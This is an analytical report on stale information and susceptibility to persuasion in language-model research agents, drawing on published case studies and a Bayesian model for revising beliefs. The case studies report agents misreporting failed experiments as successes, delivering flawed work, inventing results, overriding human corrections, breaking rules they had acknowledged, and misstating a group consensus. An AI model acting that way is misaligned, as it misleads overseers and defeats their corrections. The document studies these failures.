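# Stale information and susceptibility to persuasion in language-model agents' research decisions

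## Where a research agent's beliefs come from

A research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, searches for sources, runs code or experiments and writes up the findings over many steps. It makes research decisions about which question to pursue, which method, model or dataset to use, what to conclude and whether to stop. These decisions depend on the agent's beliefs, which here means only statements it acts on as true. Some were true when the model learned them but no longer are. Others came from a person, a web page or another program during the work, and the agent accepted them with too little checking. Both errors leave the agent working from a wrong premise, but they need different fixes.

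### A short project

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical assignment in which an agent must find out how the length of the learning-rate warm-up affects GRPO training in models with seven billion parameters. The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. During warm-up, the rate rises from near zero to its full value. GRPO is a training method in which a model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from those that score above the group's average. The question leaves much undecided, even though it looks narrow.

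A supervisor who gives an agent a research question will probably give it other material too. In the system that *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes, the user also supplies constraints, datasets, the output format and any preliminary hypotheses, so an opinion can enter the project before the agent reads anything. Suppose the supervisor mentions that she expects a long warm-up to help. The agent then searches the literature, writes or revises a working hypothesis based on what it finds, and sends back a plan.

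The agent next makes the choices that determine what the experiment can show. The question specifies the model's size but not its name, so the agent has to pick one of many seven-billion-parameter models. It also has to choose a set of maths problems to train the model on, a measure of success and a baseline, the standard set-up against which it will compare the others. *ReasFlow* (2026) presents a system for applied mathematics whose experiment agent plans these choices by searching knowledge extracted from existing papers. An agent without such a collection relies on its own search results or on what its language model learned in training.

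Suppose an agent tries five warm-up lengths and repeats each one three times, for a total of fifteen training runs. It reads the logs, computes averages, draws the curves and writes the report. The agent may also decide when to stop. In the workflow of *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, the system may return an empty plan once it judges that it has met the objective. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) divides the research process into six stages, from literature review to finished manuscript, and an agent can get a fact wrong in any of them.

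### Weights, context and memory store

The agent's information sits in three places, and each goes out of date in its own way.

Parametric knowledge is what the model absorbed into its weights in training, before the agent received any assignment. Ordinary use of the model doesn't change it, so every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Developers can continue training on newer text, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) points out that this is often impractical for large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages what the model already knew. As a result, major updates are rare.

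The training data of a model released in the autumn often doesn't cover that summer, because developers need time between gathering the data and releasing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model that reached its first customers in September 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30. Developers also build new models on top of older ones, so a higher version number is weak evidence of fresher knowledge. Gemini 3.8 Flash builds on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may reach only to January 2025. Google's *Gemini models* lists that earlier date as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, last updated in June 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, last updated that November. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, January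 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

A model's knowledge also thins out unevenly, so a single cutoff date cannot fully describe it. For a model released on November 24, 2025, Anthropic reports training data through August 2025 but reliable knowledge only through May. People keep writing about events long after they happen, so the last months before any model's cutoff are probably thinly covered in its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) defines a model's "effective cutoff" for a particular source as the date that its knowledge of that source actually matches, which can differ from the date its developer reports. The paper attributes this gap partly to the many old pages in fresh web crawls and to deduplication filters that struggle with copies that differ slightly in wording.

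A model may have been trained on text about a change and still go by the older state of affairs. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains how this happens with programming tools: the old tool has ten years of tutorials, compared with six months of announcements for its replacement, and the model can't distinguish "widely documented" from "current". The same presumably holds for a seven-billion-parameter model that hundreds of papers used before a better one appeared.

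The context is the text a model can see at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation, retrieved pages and the output of its own code. It fills up as the agent works and, unlike the weights, can include information published the same day. Developers measure its maximum size, the context window, in tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of the company's latest models. Research can fill the window quickly. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes an agent that compares the organisms biologists use to study ageing. It reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each and records two notes. By its fifth turn, the context holds about 335,000 tokens, nearly all of them file text.

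Context goes stale when the agent retrieves a page that is already out of date, or when the facts change after it reads a current one. Searching again can correct stale information in both the context and the weights, but the agent has to see a reason to search. Pęzik and colleagues note that even models with access to search may fail to recognise that a question depends on the date. For example, an agent that is confident it knows which small model is best may never look it up.

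A memory store consists of notes that are kept outside the model and later returned to its context. In an example from He, the agent writes to files that persist between sessions, so that in the next session it can start from the finding that killifish are the shortest-lived vertebrates instead of working it out again. Each memory has a write time, when the agent stores or revises it, and a read time, when the agent retrieves and uses it. A memory that was accurate at write time can be false by read time, even if the file hasn't changed.

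A memory can become outdated without anyone contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The remark doesn't mention the bicycle, but the old memory is now a bad basis for planning this week's commute. Retrieval by similarity of meaning can make this problem worse, because a question about commuting resembles the note on cycling more closely than it resembles the remark about the leg. Similarly, a research agent's note that the lab's graphics cards can handle only small batches of data becomes outdated when someone mentions in passing that the lab has new machines.

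### What gets lost in shortening

A long project can outgrow any context window. The system can then drop the oldest text (truncation) or replace the history with a shorter version, usually written by a language model (compaction). *CompAct-Bench* (2026) makes this distinction. Compaction is one kind of consolidation, the rewriting of conversation or notes into shorter stored statements. An agent also consolidates when it merges notes in its memory store. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine, and agent systems trigger it well before the window is full because models recall details less reliably from a crowded context.

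Min and Chen (2026) describe the usual cycle in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. Once the context exceeds a budget, a language model replaces the previous summary and everything that has happened since with a new summary. The agent continues from its original instructions, the new summary and the most recent exchange, which is kept word for word. The next round shortens that summary along with the newer material, and *You don't need long context* (2026) observes that compacting already compacted text loses still more information.

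*KVMem* (2026) explains why better summarising can't remove the problem entirely. Because shortening a history discards information, two different histories can end up with the same shortened form. If a later question depends on a difference between them, the shortened form isn't enough to answer it. In the warm-up project, a history in which the seventh run used batches of 64 problems and one in which it used batches of 128 might both shrink to "run 7 finished normally", because nobody knew at that point that batch size would matter.

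Information that leaves the context can still be stored elsewhere in the project, however. *You don't need long context* separates information that must stay in view from information an agent could look up when it needs it. A log file on disk would preserve the batch size, but the agent would still have to realise that it should open the file.

Shortening can also strip out provenance, the record of who said something, when, and on what evidence. For example, the supervisor might remark on Monday that she has heard the new release of the maths dataset contains wrong answers, though she hasn't checked. By Wednesday the summary might read, "Use the old release; the new one has errors." It omits the speaker, the date and the fact that she hadn't checked, so the agent can no longer tell whether the claim came from a test or from hearsay. Nothing prompts the agent to ask whether the publisher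 has since fixed the release, either.

The summariser can also add material. Min and Chen point out that compaction instructions commonly ask for decisions and next steps, so the summary presents the summariser's inferences in the same form as the agent's observations, and later steps treat both as established. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that the agent can't detect such errors from the compacted text alone. It would have to return to the original record, if the system kept one.

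### Four ways to be wrong

Stale information was true when the model learned it or the agent stored it, but is no longer true. In the warm-up project, the agent might choose a model as the strongest of its size because that model was the strongest when the agent's training data ended.

Persuasion is a change in a model's stated belief or action that another party causes by saying something, whether or not it is true. Suppose an agent plans to use the new release of a dataset, but switches after its supervisor calls that release faulty. If the supervisor is right, persuasion improved the project. The definition includes both true and false claims because the agent often can't tell at the time whether a claim corrects an error or introduces one. When the agent should yield is a separate question.

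Sycophancy is narrower. It means agreeing with a person because that person holds the view, when the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the fifteen runs show no difference between long and short warm-ups, and the agent writes that long warm-ups "look promising" because the supervisor said at the outset that she expected them to help. She offered no argument, and the agent may never have held a different view. Anthropic (2026) tests its models for misleading behaviours, including agreeing with users too readily.

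Hallucination is a different fault from all of these. Anthropic explains it as "stating false information as if it were true", which also covers outdated facts. It is more useful here to limit the term to cases where the model invents something that was never true, such as a nonexistent paper on warm-up or an accuracy figure that no run produced.

How to catch an error depends on which kind it is. The first attempt to find an invented paper usually fails. A stale claim has real sources, and an agent that checks it will find old papers and rankings that agree with one another, so the agent has to compare dates and look for something newer. With a claim that came from another person, the agent needs to know who made it and what they based it on. In practice the categories overlap. An invented figure that the agent saves to its memory store later looks like any other note, and a supervisor can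 in good faith pass on a claim that stopped being true last year.

### Why an early choice costs more

A research decision becomes the starting point for further work, so a wrong one can waste more work than a wrong answer in a chat, which takes up one reply and which the reader can doubt, look up or ask about again. *Idea2Plan* (2025) notes more generally that planning directly affects the quality of what an agent later carries out. If the agent picks an outdated model on the first day, it writes training code for that model, tunes the settings to it, spends fifteen runs on it and compares the results with papers that used it too. Catching the mistake before the first run takes one search, whereas an agent that notices it after the write-up may have to redo the runs, the analysis and most of the text.

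These mistakes are also hard to notice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists self-correction among the abilities a research agent needs, which it describes as detecting failed experiments and retrying them with different parameters. Training an outdated model doesn't fail in that sense. The code runs, the curves look sensible and the numbers are correct for that model, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider its choice of model. By then, memory consolidation may have kept the choice and dropped the reasons for it.

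Early mistakes do the most harm in choices that later steps build on without reconsidering. An agent makes many of those choices near the start of a project, when it has read the least. Other early mistakes matter less. A finding about warm-up might carry over to newer models, and a poor choice of plotting software does little harm.

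## Case studies of agents doing research

Several research teams have let agents carry a project from question to paper and then published what went wrong. These accounts can follow a bad choice to its consequences, which a short test can't do. Stale information and susceptibility to persuasion explain only some of the failures, and many failures have more than one plausible cause.

### Four attempts at a machine-learning paper

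*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to get from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper with little human help. Six agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposed ideas, wrote hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised plans and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the agents worked from a shared folder. People decided which ideas went forward and stopped most of the failing experiments.

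Three research attempts by agents failed, and the fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025. This experimental conference required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Two of the recurring faults came from stale information. The experiments ran on Modal, a service that rents out computing power, and Claude Code kept using an outdated "mount" command to make local files available there, despite updated documentation and written instructions in the project's plan. The second fault was in a project on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that researchers use to study teamwork between agents. The agent had instructions to search for the most recent version of the software, but it skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2 of hanabi-learning-env, a DeepMind package that nobody maintains any more.

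In both cases the agent could have found the correct information. It had the current Modal documentation in one case and an instruction to look in the Hanabi case, but it still relied on what the model had learned in training. Supplying newer information is therefore not always enough, though measuring how often models write outdated code requires controlled tests.

Trehan and Chopra give two more examples under the same heading, "bias on training data", and neither involves an expired fact. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for testing a model's safeguards, and some requests have a separate context field. The agent loaded the "Prompt" and "Response" columns it expected, a common format that HarmBench doesn't follow, and at first ignored the context. In the other example, the agent had to rebuild Dreamer, a method from 2020, as a baseline. The instructions mentioned modern practice,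 so it rewrote the original TensorFlow code in PyTorch, a rival toolkit. Among other errors, the rewrite used dummy rewards in place of real ones, and the baseline performed 95% below published results.

The agent chose familiar options, only some of which were out of date. A list of release dates would therefore have been at most a partial remedy. It might have steered the agent away from the Hanabi package, but it would not have helped with the HarmBench columns.

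The agent also returned to stale choices after people had corrected them. In the Hanabi project, it switched to a different package when told to. Later, when the program failed for an unrelated reason, it blamed the new import and restored the old one. Trehan and Chopra saw the same pattern with library versions in general. Presumably, a model that has seen the old line many times is more likely to treat the unfamiliar one as the cause of an error. Forgetting may also contribute, since the coding agent lost track of earlier decisions as its sessions grew longer and made up experimental settings that the plan already specified. We can't separate these two explanations from the case study alone.

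To counter outdated defaults, Trehan and Chopra kept the names of libraries and datasets out of the early planning stages, because a planner that names them early tends to name old ones. They then supplied documentation for the specific library when the agent wrote the code. The relapses after errors still continued. They also concluded from the Hanabi failure that agents writing code need to look up current information themselves, instead of relying on what an earlier agent in the pipeline produced from memory.

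To reduce forgetting, the researchers added a configuration file that every task prompt pointed to, and a log that Claude Code wrote at the end of each session. Claude Code was told to record completed work, decisions with their reasons, and the names of changed files. It was also told not to summarise or overwrite earlier entries, and not to include "next steps". These rules guard against known hazards of compaction. The logs helped, but they grew long, and the number of files became a problem too. Because the aim was to publish a paper, nobody tested the changes one at a time, so it is unknown which of them mattered.

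The evaluating agent also relied on the executing agent's reports instead of the raw logs, so it repeated claims of success from experiments that had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra suspect that training which rewards agreeable answers makes models favour good news. That is a guess, and the agent may simply have used the reports because they were shorter than the logs and in the same folder.

The successful project also had outdated Modal calls and failed imports, so these errors don't always make a project fail. It began with the idea that a model would give inconsistent answers to a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around its safety training, and that measuring the inconsistency would expose the attack. When the first test went badly, the agent in charge of revisions gave up this idea and proposed studying why the method failed. The published paper reports that the method missed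 between 85% and 98% of the attacks. The reviewers, three AI systems and one person, mostly rated the result a borderline accept.

### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a newer model and a stricter test. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. The findings were neither online nor in the model's training data, so an agent couldn't look them up. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one or two of the paper's authors then graded the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

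One question was about the personas language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has drifted beyond what the model can handle. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. It ran in OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent tools and lets it start subagents, which are copies of the model that do parts of the work.

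The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the table paper scored 1, both clear rejections. They failed because of decisions the agents made after forming their opening hypotheses, not because of poor engineering. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, and the human authors found the opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

Because agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too soon, Kirgis and colleagues blocked the agents from writing during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but after 5 hours it had some basic positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The table agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial tests, and then argued that no detector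 of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent never reconsidered, although about 110 hours of the original schedule remained.

The agents quickly accepted weak results from the first day as settled facts and based the rest of the week's work on them. These results had not gone out of date in the ordinary sense. Later criticism was much stronger than this early evidence, but it did not persuade the agents.

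Most of that criticism came from other AI systems. A subagent that saw only the finished document reviewed each draft, and the agents could also consult three outside reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight, placing it above the subagent's repeated unfavourable reviews, and cited it in their final reports.

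The agents responded to the unfavourable reviews by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they kept the data and methods criticised in the reviews. The AI reviewers had found many of the flaws that the human experts later judged most serious, but had listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave them all roughly equal weight. Counting the comments addressed would have made these agents look much more open to correction than they were.

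Some checks worked. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. The table agent also found a statistical error in a replication that had briefly seemed to overturn the agent's negative conclusion. Checking the replication was good practice, although the extra scrutiny went to a result that contradicted what the agent had already concluded.

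The agents followed their instructions less closely as the week went on. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run and later broke them. Both papers exceeded the length limit, and only one agent used the paid review available to each. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to compaction, which fits what is known about shortened histories. However, a software fault complicates this explanation. It forced the researchers to reset the table agent's session fourteen times and the personas agent's five times, and the agents lost accumulated context with each reset. The researchers doubt that the resets mattered much, since the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of resets. This evidence is weak because there were only two runs and both had resets.

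The agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues think the models have learned from human writing how long work takes and don't recognise that an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If so, the agents were relying on accurate estimates of how long people take, which never applied to agents.

To find out whether OpenClaw or the choice of model explained the failures, the researchers repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Like the Claude runs, it ran experiments that were too small, reported a negative finding and contributed nothing new. Its one improvement was finding a real dataset that had drifted, whereas the Claude runs had relied almost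 entirely on artificial changes. The repeat makes it less likely that a single model or program caused the failures on this question, but the researchers did not repeat the personas project.

The coauthors disagree about the cause. The paper describes a lack of creativity and judgement, but some coauthors prefer "epistemic lock-in", where an early belief becomes too entrenched to revise, and others see faulty reasoning. These explanations suggest different remedies. If the cause is lock-in, a fresh subagent with no record of the failed approaches might help, and the agents could have started one but rarely did. If the model misjudges how much evidence a conclusion needs, a fresh copy would repeat the mistake. None of the runs tested whether a fresh subagent would help.

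The task may have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. The jailbreak project was also accepted for turning a failed method into a negative result, but its agent investigated why the method failed, whereas the table agent generalised from a handful of failures. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they have released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

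### Two episodes from the AI Village

The AI Village is an ongoing public experiment in which language models from several companies use virtual computers to pursue a shared goal. The agents encounter claims from one another in a group chat, and some also receive messages from the public.

AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes an assignment in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 had to fine-tune a model to lead them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, and the agents had access to Tinker, a service that offers open models for this. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, which both have eight billion parameters, but Tinker didn't offer the Llama model.

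Gemini suggested a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the suggestion, assumed that GPT-5.5, which had said nothing, agreed with Claude's own suggestion, and told Kimi that the group was close to a consensus. Kimi accepted. The agents began with 35 training examples and never had more than 89. On the tenth attempt, they got a small Qwen model running in the Village. It sent a chat message but could do nothing else. On the third day, the humans told the agents to use the most capable model available, which was another Kimi K2.6.

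At first sight, the agents seem not to have known about better models. They named an older generation of Qwen and a Llama model that wasn't on offer, which could happen if they drew candidates from memory without checking the catalogue. AI Village doesn't consider this explanation. It points to the agents' fixation on fast, cheap training, which nobody had asked for, and suggests that the agents may default to the smallest task a person could have meant. It also suggests that dozens of hours in the Village may have shifted their preferences.

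Gemini's message partly tests whether Claude Opus 4.7 passed over newer models because it didn't know about them. The message named one, and Claude kept to its choice. This favours the writers' explanation for the final decision. It is weaker evidence about how the first two names came up, and the unavailable Llama model still looks like a guess from memory. The shortlist may have come from stale knowledge, and Claude may then have chosen from it based on a preference for speed.

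The episode also involved persuasion. Kimi agreed after hearing of a near-consensus that didn't exist, which ruled out the better option Gemini had raised. The humans later succeeded with much the same advice, but by then the small model had visibly failed, so their success doesn't prove that agents trust people more than they trust one another.

The other episode took place in November 2025, when the Village's agents were writing blogs. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on November 25. A stranger privately sent it two lines from a W. B. Yeats poem and said it was vital to remember them because they would be important soon. The agent recognised the poem, replied that it was intrigued, and saved the lines in its memory file under a heading marked critical.

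The agent recorded in its note who had made the claim, but it also accepted the stranger's estimate of the note's importance without other evidence. In a research project, an agent that stored a stranger's advice this way would prioritize it in every later session.

The next day, Claude Opus 4.5 told the other agents that it had answered a reader's comment on its blog. The comment asked whether models trained to follow instructions are too gullible for long tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought the comment was on its own blog, searched there and found nothing. It said in the chat that the comment didn't appear to exist and that this was the day's fourth "false completion".

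Claude Opus 4.5 checked the website for its reply, found an empty reply form where it expected the reply to be, and concluded that it had never written one. It told the others that it had hallucinated, then posted a second reply. Soon afterwards it found both replies on the main page, but its next blog post still called the episode a hallucination. It corrected the account in the chat only after another reader pointed out the mistake.

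The agent had unknowingly answered other comments twice that day, so its memory of what it had done was unreliable and it had some grounds for doubting it. It also tried to verify the other agent's claim, but a confusing page misled it. Gullibility is therefore only one possible explanation. The agent's check was weak because it began with the other agent's conclusion in mind, took one ambiguous screen as confirmation, and kept part of the false story after seeing the evidence against it. Nobody tested whether it would have read the empty form the same way without the false report.

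### How common these failures are

A few closely read runs can prove that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens, which other systems share it, or whether better engineering would prevent it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes the same limit. Such runs also rarely establish causes, and none of these projects ran the same agent twice with only one fact or message changed. Selection bias is another problem, since strange episodes are more likely to be written up than uneventful ones.

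Fei and colleagues built AutoResearchEval, a collection of 100 tasks based on published papers from seven scientific fields. In most tasks, the agent receives a summary of earlier work and an unresolved problem, but not the original method or findings. They tested eight agents, each consisting of a model and a program to run it. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each agent attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs.

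Experts read complete runs, including code, logs and data files, and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge based on Claude Opus 5 then labelled all 800 runs. It recorded 12,712 established failures, about sixteen per run. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest, averaging about fourteen per run.

None of the 45 patterns concerns outdated knowledge. This could mean the problem is rare in such work, but the study's design would also have made it hard to detect. The judge's knowledge has a cutoff, and it had no search tool to check whether a better method or a newer package had appeared. If outdated knowledge led an agent to use an obsolete method, the judge would probably have put the failure in a different category, such as shallow search or weak baselines.

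Fei and colleagues do have a category for uncritical acceptance, "skeptical reasoning deficit", which covers agents that take tool outputs, intermediate results from their own code or feedback from the computing environment at face value. The judge found it in 315 runs, or 39.4%, and found a qualified form in another 201. In one of these runs, MiniMax-M3 modelled how batteries age and calculated that one kind of wear was practically undetectable, although the source paper reported detecting it. The agent attributed the contradiction to physics and called it a critical finding, but the cause was a tenfold error in its units.

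Several other patterns overlap with the failures in the case studies:

| Pattern in AutoResearchEval | Runs out of 800 | Possible connection |
|---|---:|---|
| Stopping the literature search too early | 439 (54.9%) | Could leave a stale belief unchallenged |
| Missing or weak baselines | 374 (46.8%) | Could include comparisons with obsolete methods |
| Invented sources or data of unknown origin | 211 (26.4%) | Loss of provenance |
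| Staying within a narrow set of hypotheses | 184 (23.0%) | Resembles the early commitment in the personas run |
| Persisting with a failed approach | 162 (20.2%) | Resembles the missing restarts in the table run |

The third column is an interpretation, and the figures don't show how many of these runs involved a stale belief. They also provide no evidence about persuasion by people, because each agent worked alone from a written task, without opinions from a supervisor or messages from strangers.

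The percentages may also be too high. The judge was asked to list 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, or fewer if a run offered little to analyse. An automatic check sent back reports that listed too few, and the next attempt then had to list at least five more. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed well with human experts (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the experts used the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the rubric inflates the counts. Fei and colleagues are also less confident in the patterns that require judging an agent's reasoning, including uncritical acceptance.

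The most frequent pattern was that an agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. The judge recorded this in 660 runs (82.5%). One agent wrote that its headline finding was "uninterpretable" because the baseline was almost certainly broken, then opened the abstract with that finding. The judge had explicit instructions to look for this behaviour, which may have raised the number. Still, human experts saw something similar in the six-day projects, where agents responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats.

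## When an agent should change its mind

Agents in the case studies failed in opposite directions. The agent working on tabular data kept a conclusion that its reviewers had good grounds to reject, while Claude Opus 4.5 in the AI Village gave up a correct belief about its own reply because another agent couldn't find the comment. Telling both to be more open to correction would have helped the first agent but harmed the second. A better rule has to depend on what the belief is, how old it is and who is challenging it.

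### Four outcomes of a challenge

Suppose an agent believes that model A is the strongest of its size, and someone sends it a message questioning this. The belief may be right or wrong and the message may be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| Belief | Message | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | "Model B is stronger", when it isn't | Keep the belief |
| Wrong | True | "Model B is stronger", and it is | Adopt the correction |
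| Right | True | "Model B has just come out", but it is weaker | Accept the message and keep the belief |
| Wrong | False | "Model B is stronger", when only model C is | Drop the belief without adopting B |

Resistance is the share of false challenges after which an agent keeps a correct belief. Receptiveness is the share of true challenges after which it gives up a wrong one. Experiments on persuasion in conversation measure both. Both measures are needed because an agent that never changes its mind has perfect resistance but no receptiveness.

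The last two rows of the table are easy to overlook. An agent can be misled by a true message if it reads too much into it, for instance by assuming that a newer model must be better. An agent can also change its answer from A to B when the correct answer is C, in which case it is still wrong.

### Weighing age and testimony

Bayes' rule gives the ideal response to a message. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false:

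odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how reliable a speaker is on the point in question. It is the probability that she would make a claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would make it if it were false. If she reports a change in 60% of the cases where one has happened and 20% of the cases where none has, her report of a change has a likelihood ratio of 3. If she is equally likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1, and her claim should not change anyone's belief, however confident she sounds.

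The odds that a belief is true before the message arrives depend partly on the belief's age. If facts of a given kind have a half-life of h months, the probability that one is still true after t months is 2^(−t/h).

Suppose an agent learned nine months ago which small model was strongest, and that such facts have a half-life of twelve months. The probability that the fact still holds is 2^(−9/12), or 0.59, so the probability that it has changed is 0.41, which gives odds of about 0.68. If a speaker with a likelihood ratio of 3 now says the fact has changed, the odds triple to about 2.05, a probability of 0.67.

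Suppose the same speaker says the same words about a fact with a half-life of a hundred years. The probability that the fact has changed after nine months is only 0.005, and her statement raises it to 0.015. The agent should probably believe her in the first case but not in this one, although she is equally reliable in both.

The half-life is an estimate, which an agent might base on how often similar facts changed in the past. It doesn't have to be exact. In the first case, a half-life of 8 months instead of 12 would give a final probability of 0.78, and 18 months would give 0.55, so a change remains more likely than not. The formula also assumes a constant rate of change, which is a more serious simplification. Some facts change on a known date, such as a conference deadline, and an agent should use that date instead. The agent also needs to know when the fact was last true, which is hard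 for parametric knowledge because a model's effective cutoff varies from one source to another.

### The cost of yielding and of refusing

Whether to act on a probability of 0.67 depends on the price of each mistake. Let M be the cost of a missed correction and F the cost of a false acceptance. Consider only claims that a fact has changed, which are true exactly when the agent's belief is wrong. If a share q of these challenges are true, the expected loss per challenge is:

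L = q × (1 − receptiveness) × M + (1 − q) × (1 − resistance) × F

Suppose a single challenge to an agent's belief has probability p of being true. If M is the loss from missing a real change and F is the loss from switching by mistake, the expected loss is pM for keeping the belief and (1 − p)F for yielding. The agent should therefore yield when p is greater than F / (M + F). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent should accept the claim about the small model. If switching by mistake would be three times as bad as missing a real change, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the agent should keep its belief unless it can find out more.

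An agent that yields to a fraction y of all challenges, whatever their content, can't distinguish these situations. Its receptiveness is y and its resistance is 1 − y, so training or instructing it to yield more often raises its receptiveness by as much as it lowers its resistance.

The two facts above show how a date can help an agent judge a challenge. Suppose the agent receives 100 challenges to beliefs that are nine months old, all from speakers with a likelihood ratio of 3. Half concern facts with a twelve-month half-life, and half concern facts with a hundred-year half-life. On average, about 34 are true, nearly all of them about the fast-changing facts.

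| Policy | Missed corrections | False acceptances |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never yield | 34 | 0 |
| Always yield | 0 | 66 |
| Yield to half, at random | 17 | 33 |
| Yield only on fast-changing facts | 1 | 16 |

The last two policies yield equally often, but the one that uses dates makes far fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Provenance helps in the same way, because it lets the agent assign different likelihood ratios to the same words. A supervisor's claim that a dataset contains errors might deserve a ratio of 3 if the supervisor heard it from someone else, and 30 if the supervisor tested the dataset. A ratio of 30 would raise the 0.41 in the example to 0.95.

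Some experimental evidence supports this. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a memory that applies Bayes' rule to conflicting statements about a fact. When it was set to treat all sources as equally reliable, it scored 67.1 out of 100 at predicting the current value, worse than the 73.5 for keeping the latest statement. When given each source's real reliability, it scored 100, against 74.3 for the latest statement. The statements were synthetic and the program was given the reliabilities, so the result supports the principle but doesn't show that an agent could estimate those reliabilities itself.

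Confident wording is a poor sign of reliability, because anyone who controls the text of a message can make it sound confident. Singh had a language model estimate reliability from phrasing. On a scale from 0 to 1, false statements written in an authoritative style, with words like "confirmed" and "verified", received an average of 0.96, while hedged ones received 0.25.

### When a check is worth its cost

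An agent can check a speaker's claim instead of simply believing or ignoring it. Without a check, it does best to take the option with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. A check that always gives the right answer removes that loss, so it is worth making when the resources it uses are worth less than the loss.

Suppose the fifteen warm-up runs take 60 GPU-hours in total, and either mistake would waste all of them. After the challenge about the small model, the agent's best choice is to yield, but the expected loss is still 0.33 × 60, or about 20 GPU-hours, so it should be willing to use up to that much to check whether the challenge is right. For the slow-changing fact, the limit is 0.015 × 60, or just under one GPU-hour. A quick search is justified in both cases, but a day of test runs is not.

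The same calculation applies before anyone challenges the agent. The probability that the small model has been overtaken is then 0.41, and a check is worth up to 24 hours. This is more than after the challenge, because a check is most valuable when the probability is closest to the agent's switching point, here 0.5. An agent that verifies its beliefs only when someone disputes them will miss many of the most valuable checks, because a belief's age alone can be reason enough to check it.

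Real checks make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, acting on its result still leaves an expected loss of 6 hours, so after the challenge the check is worth about 14 hours instead of 20. For the slow-changing fact, the check is worth nothing to this decision because its result can't alter what the agent should do. Even if it reported a change, the probability that the fact had changed would rise only to 0.12, and the agent should still keep its belief.

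Checking a belief also requires newer information, and sometimes the belief itself prevents the agent from getting any. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that records "API X failed" after several timeouts, when the service may only have been limiting its requests. The agent then avoids the service and never sees it working again. It has to retry the service deliberately, because its ordinary work will no longer show whether the service works.

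### Repeated and copied testimony

Two speakers who found out independently that a fact has changed provide more evidence than one. If each one's report has a likelihood ratio of 3, the ratios multiply to 9, and the probability in the small-model example rises from 0.41 to 0.86.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the second speaker's message depends on the facts independently of what the first speaker said. The general rule is to multiply the first ratio by the ratio for the second message *given the first message*. Someone who only repeats what she heard would have done so whether or not it was true, so her ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.67. If the two speakers relied partly on the same source, the result falls between these two cases.

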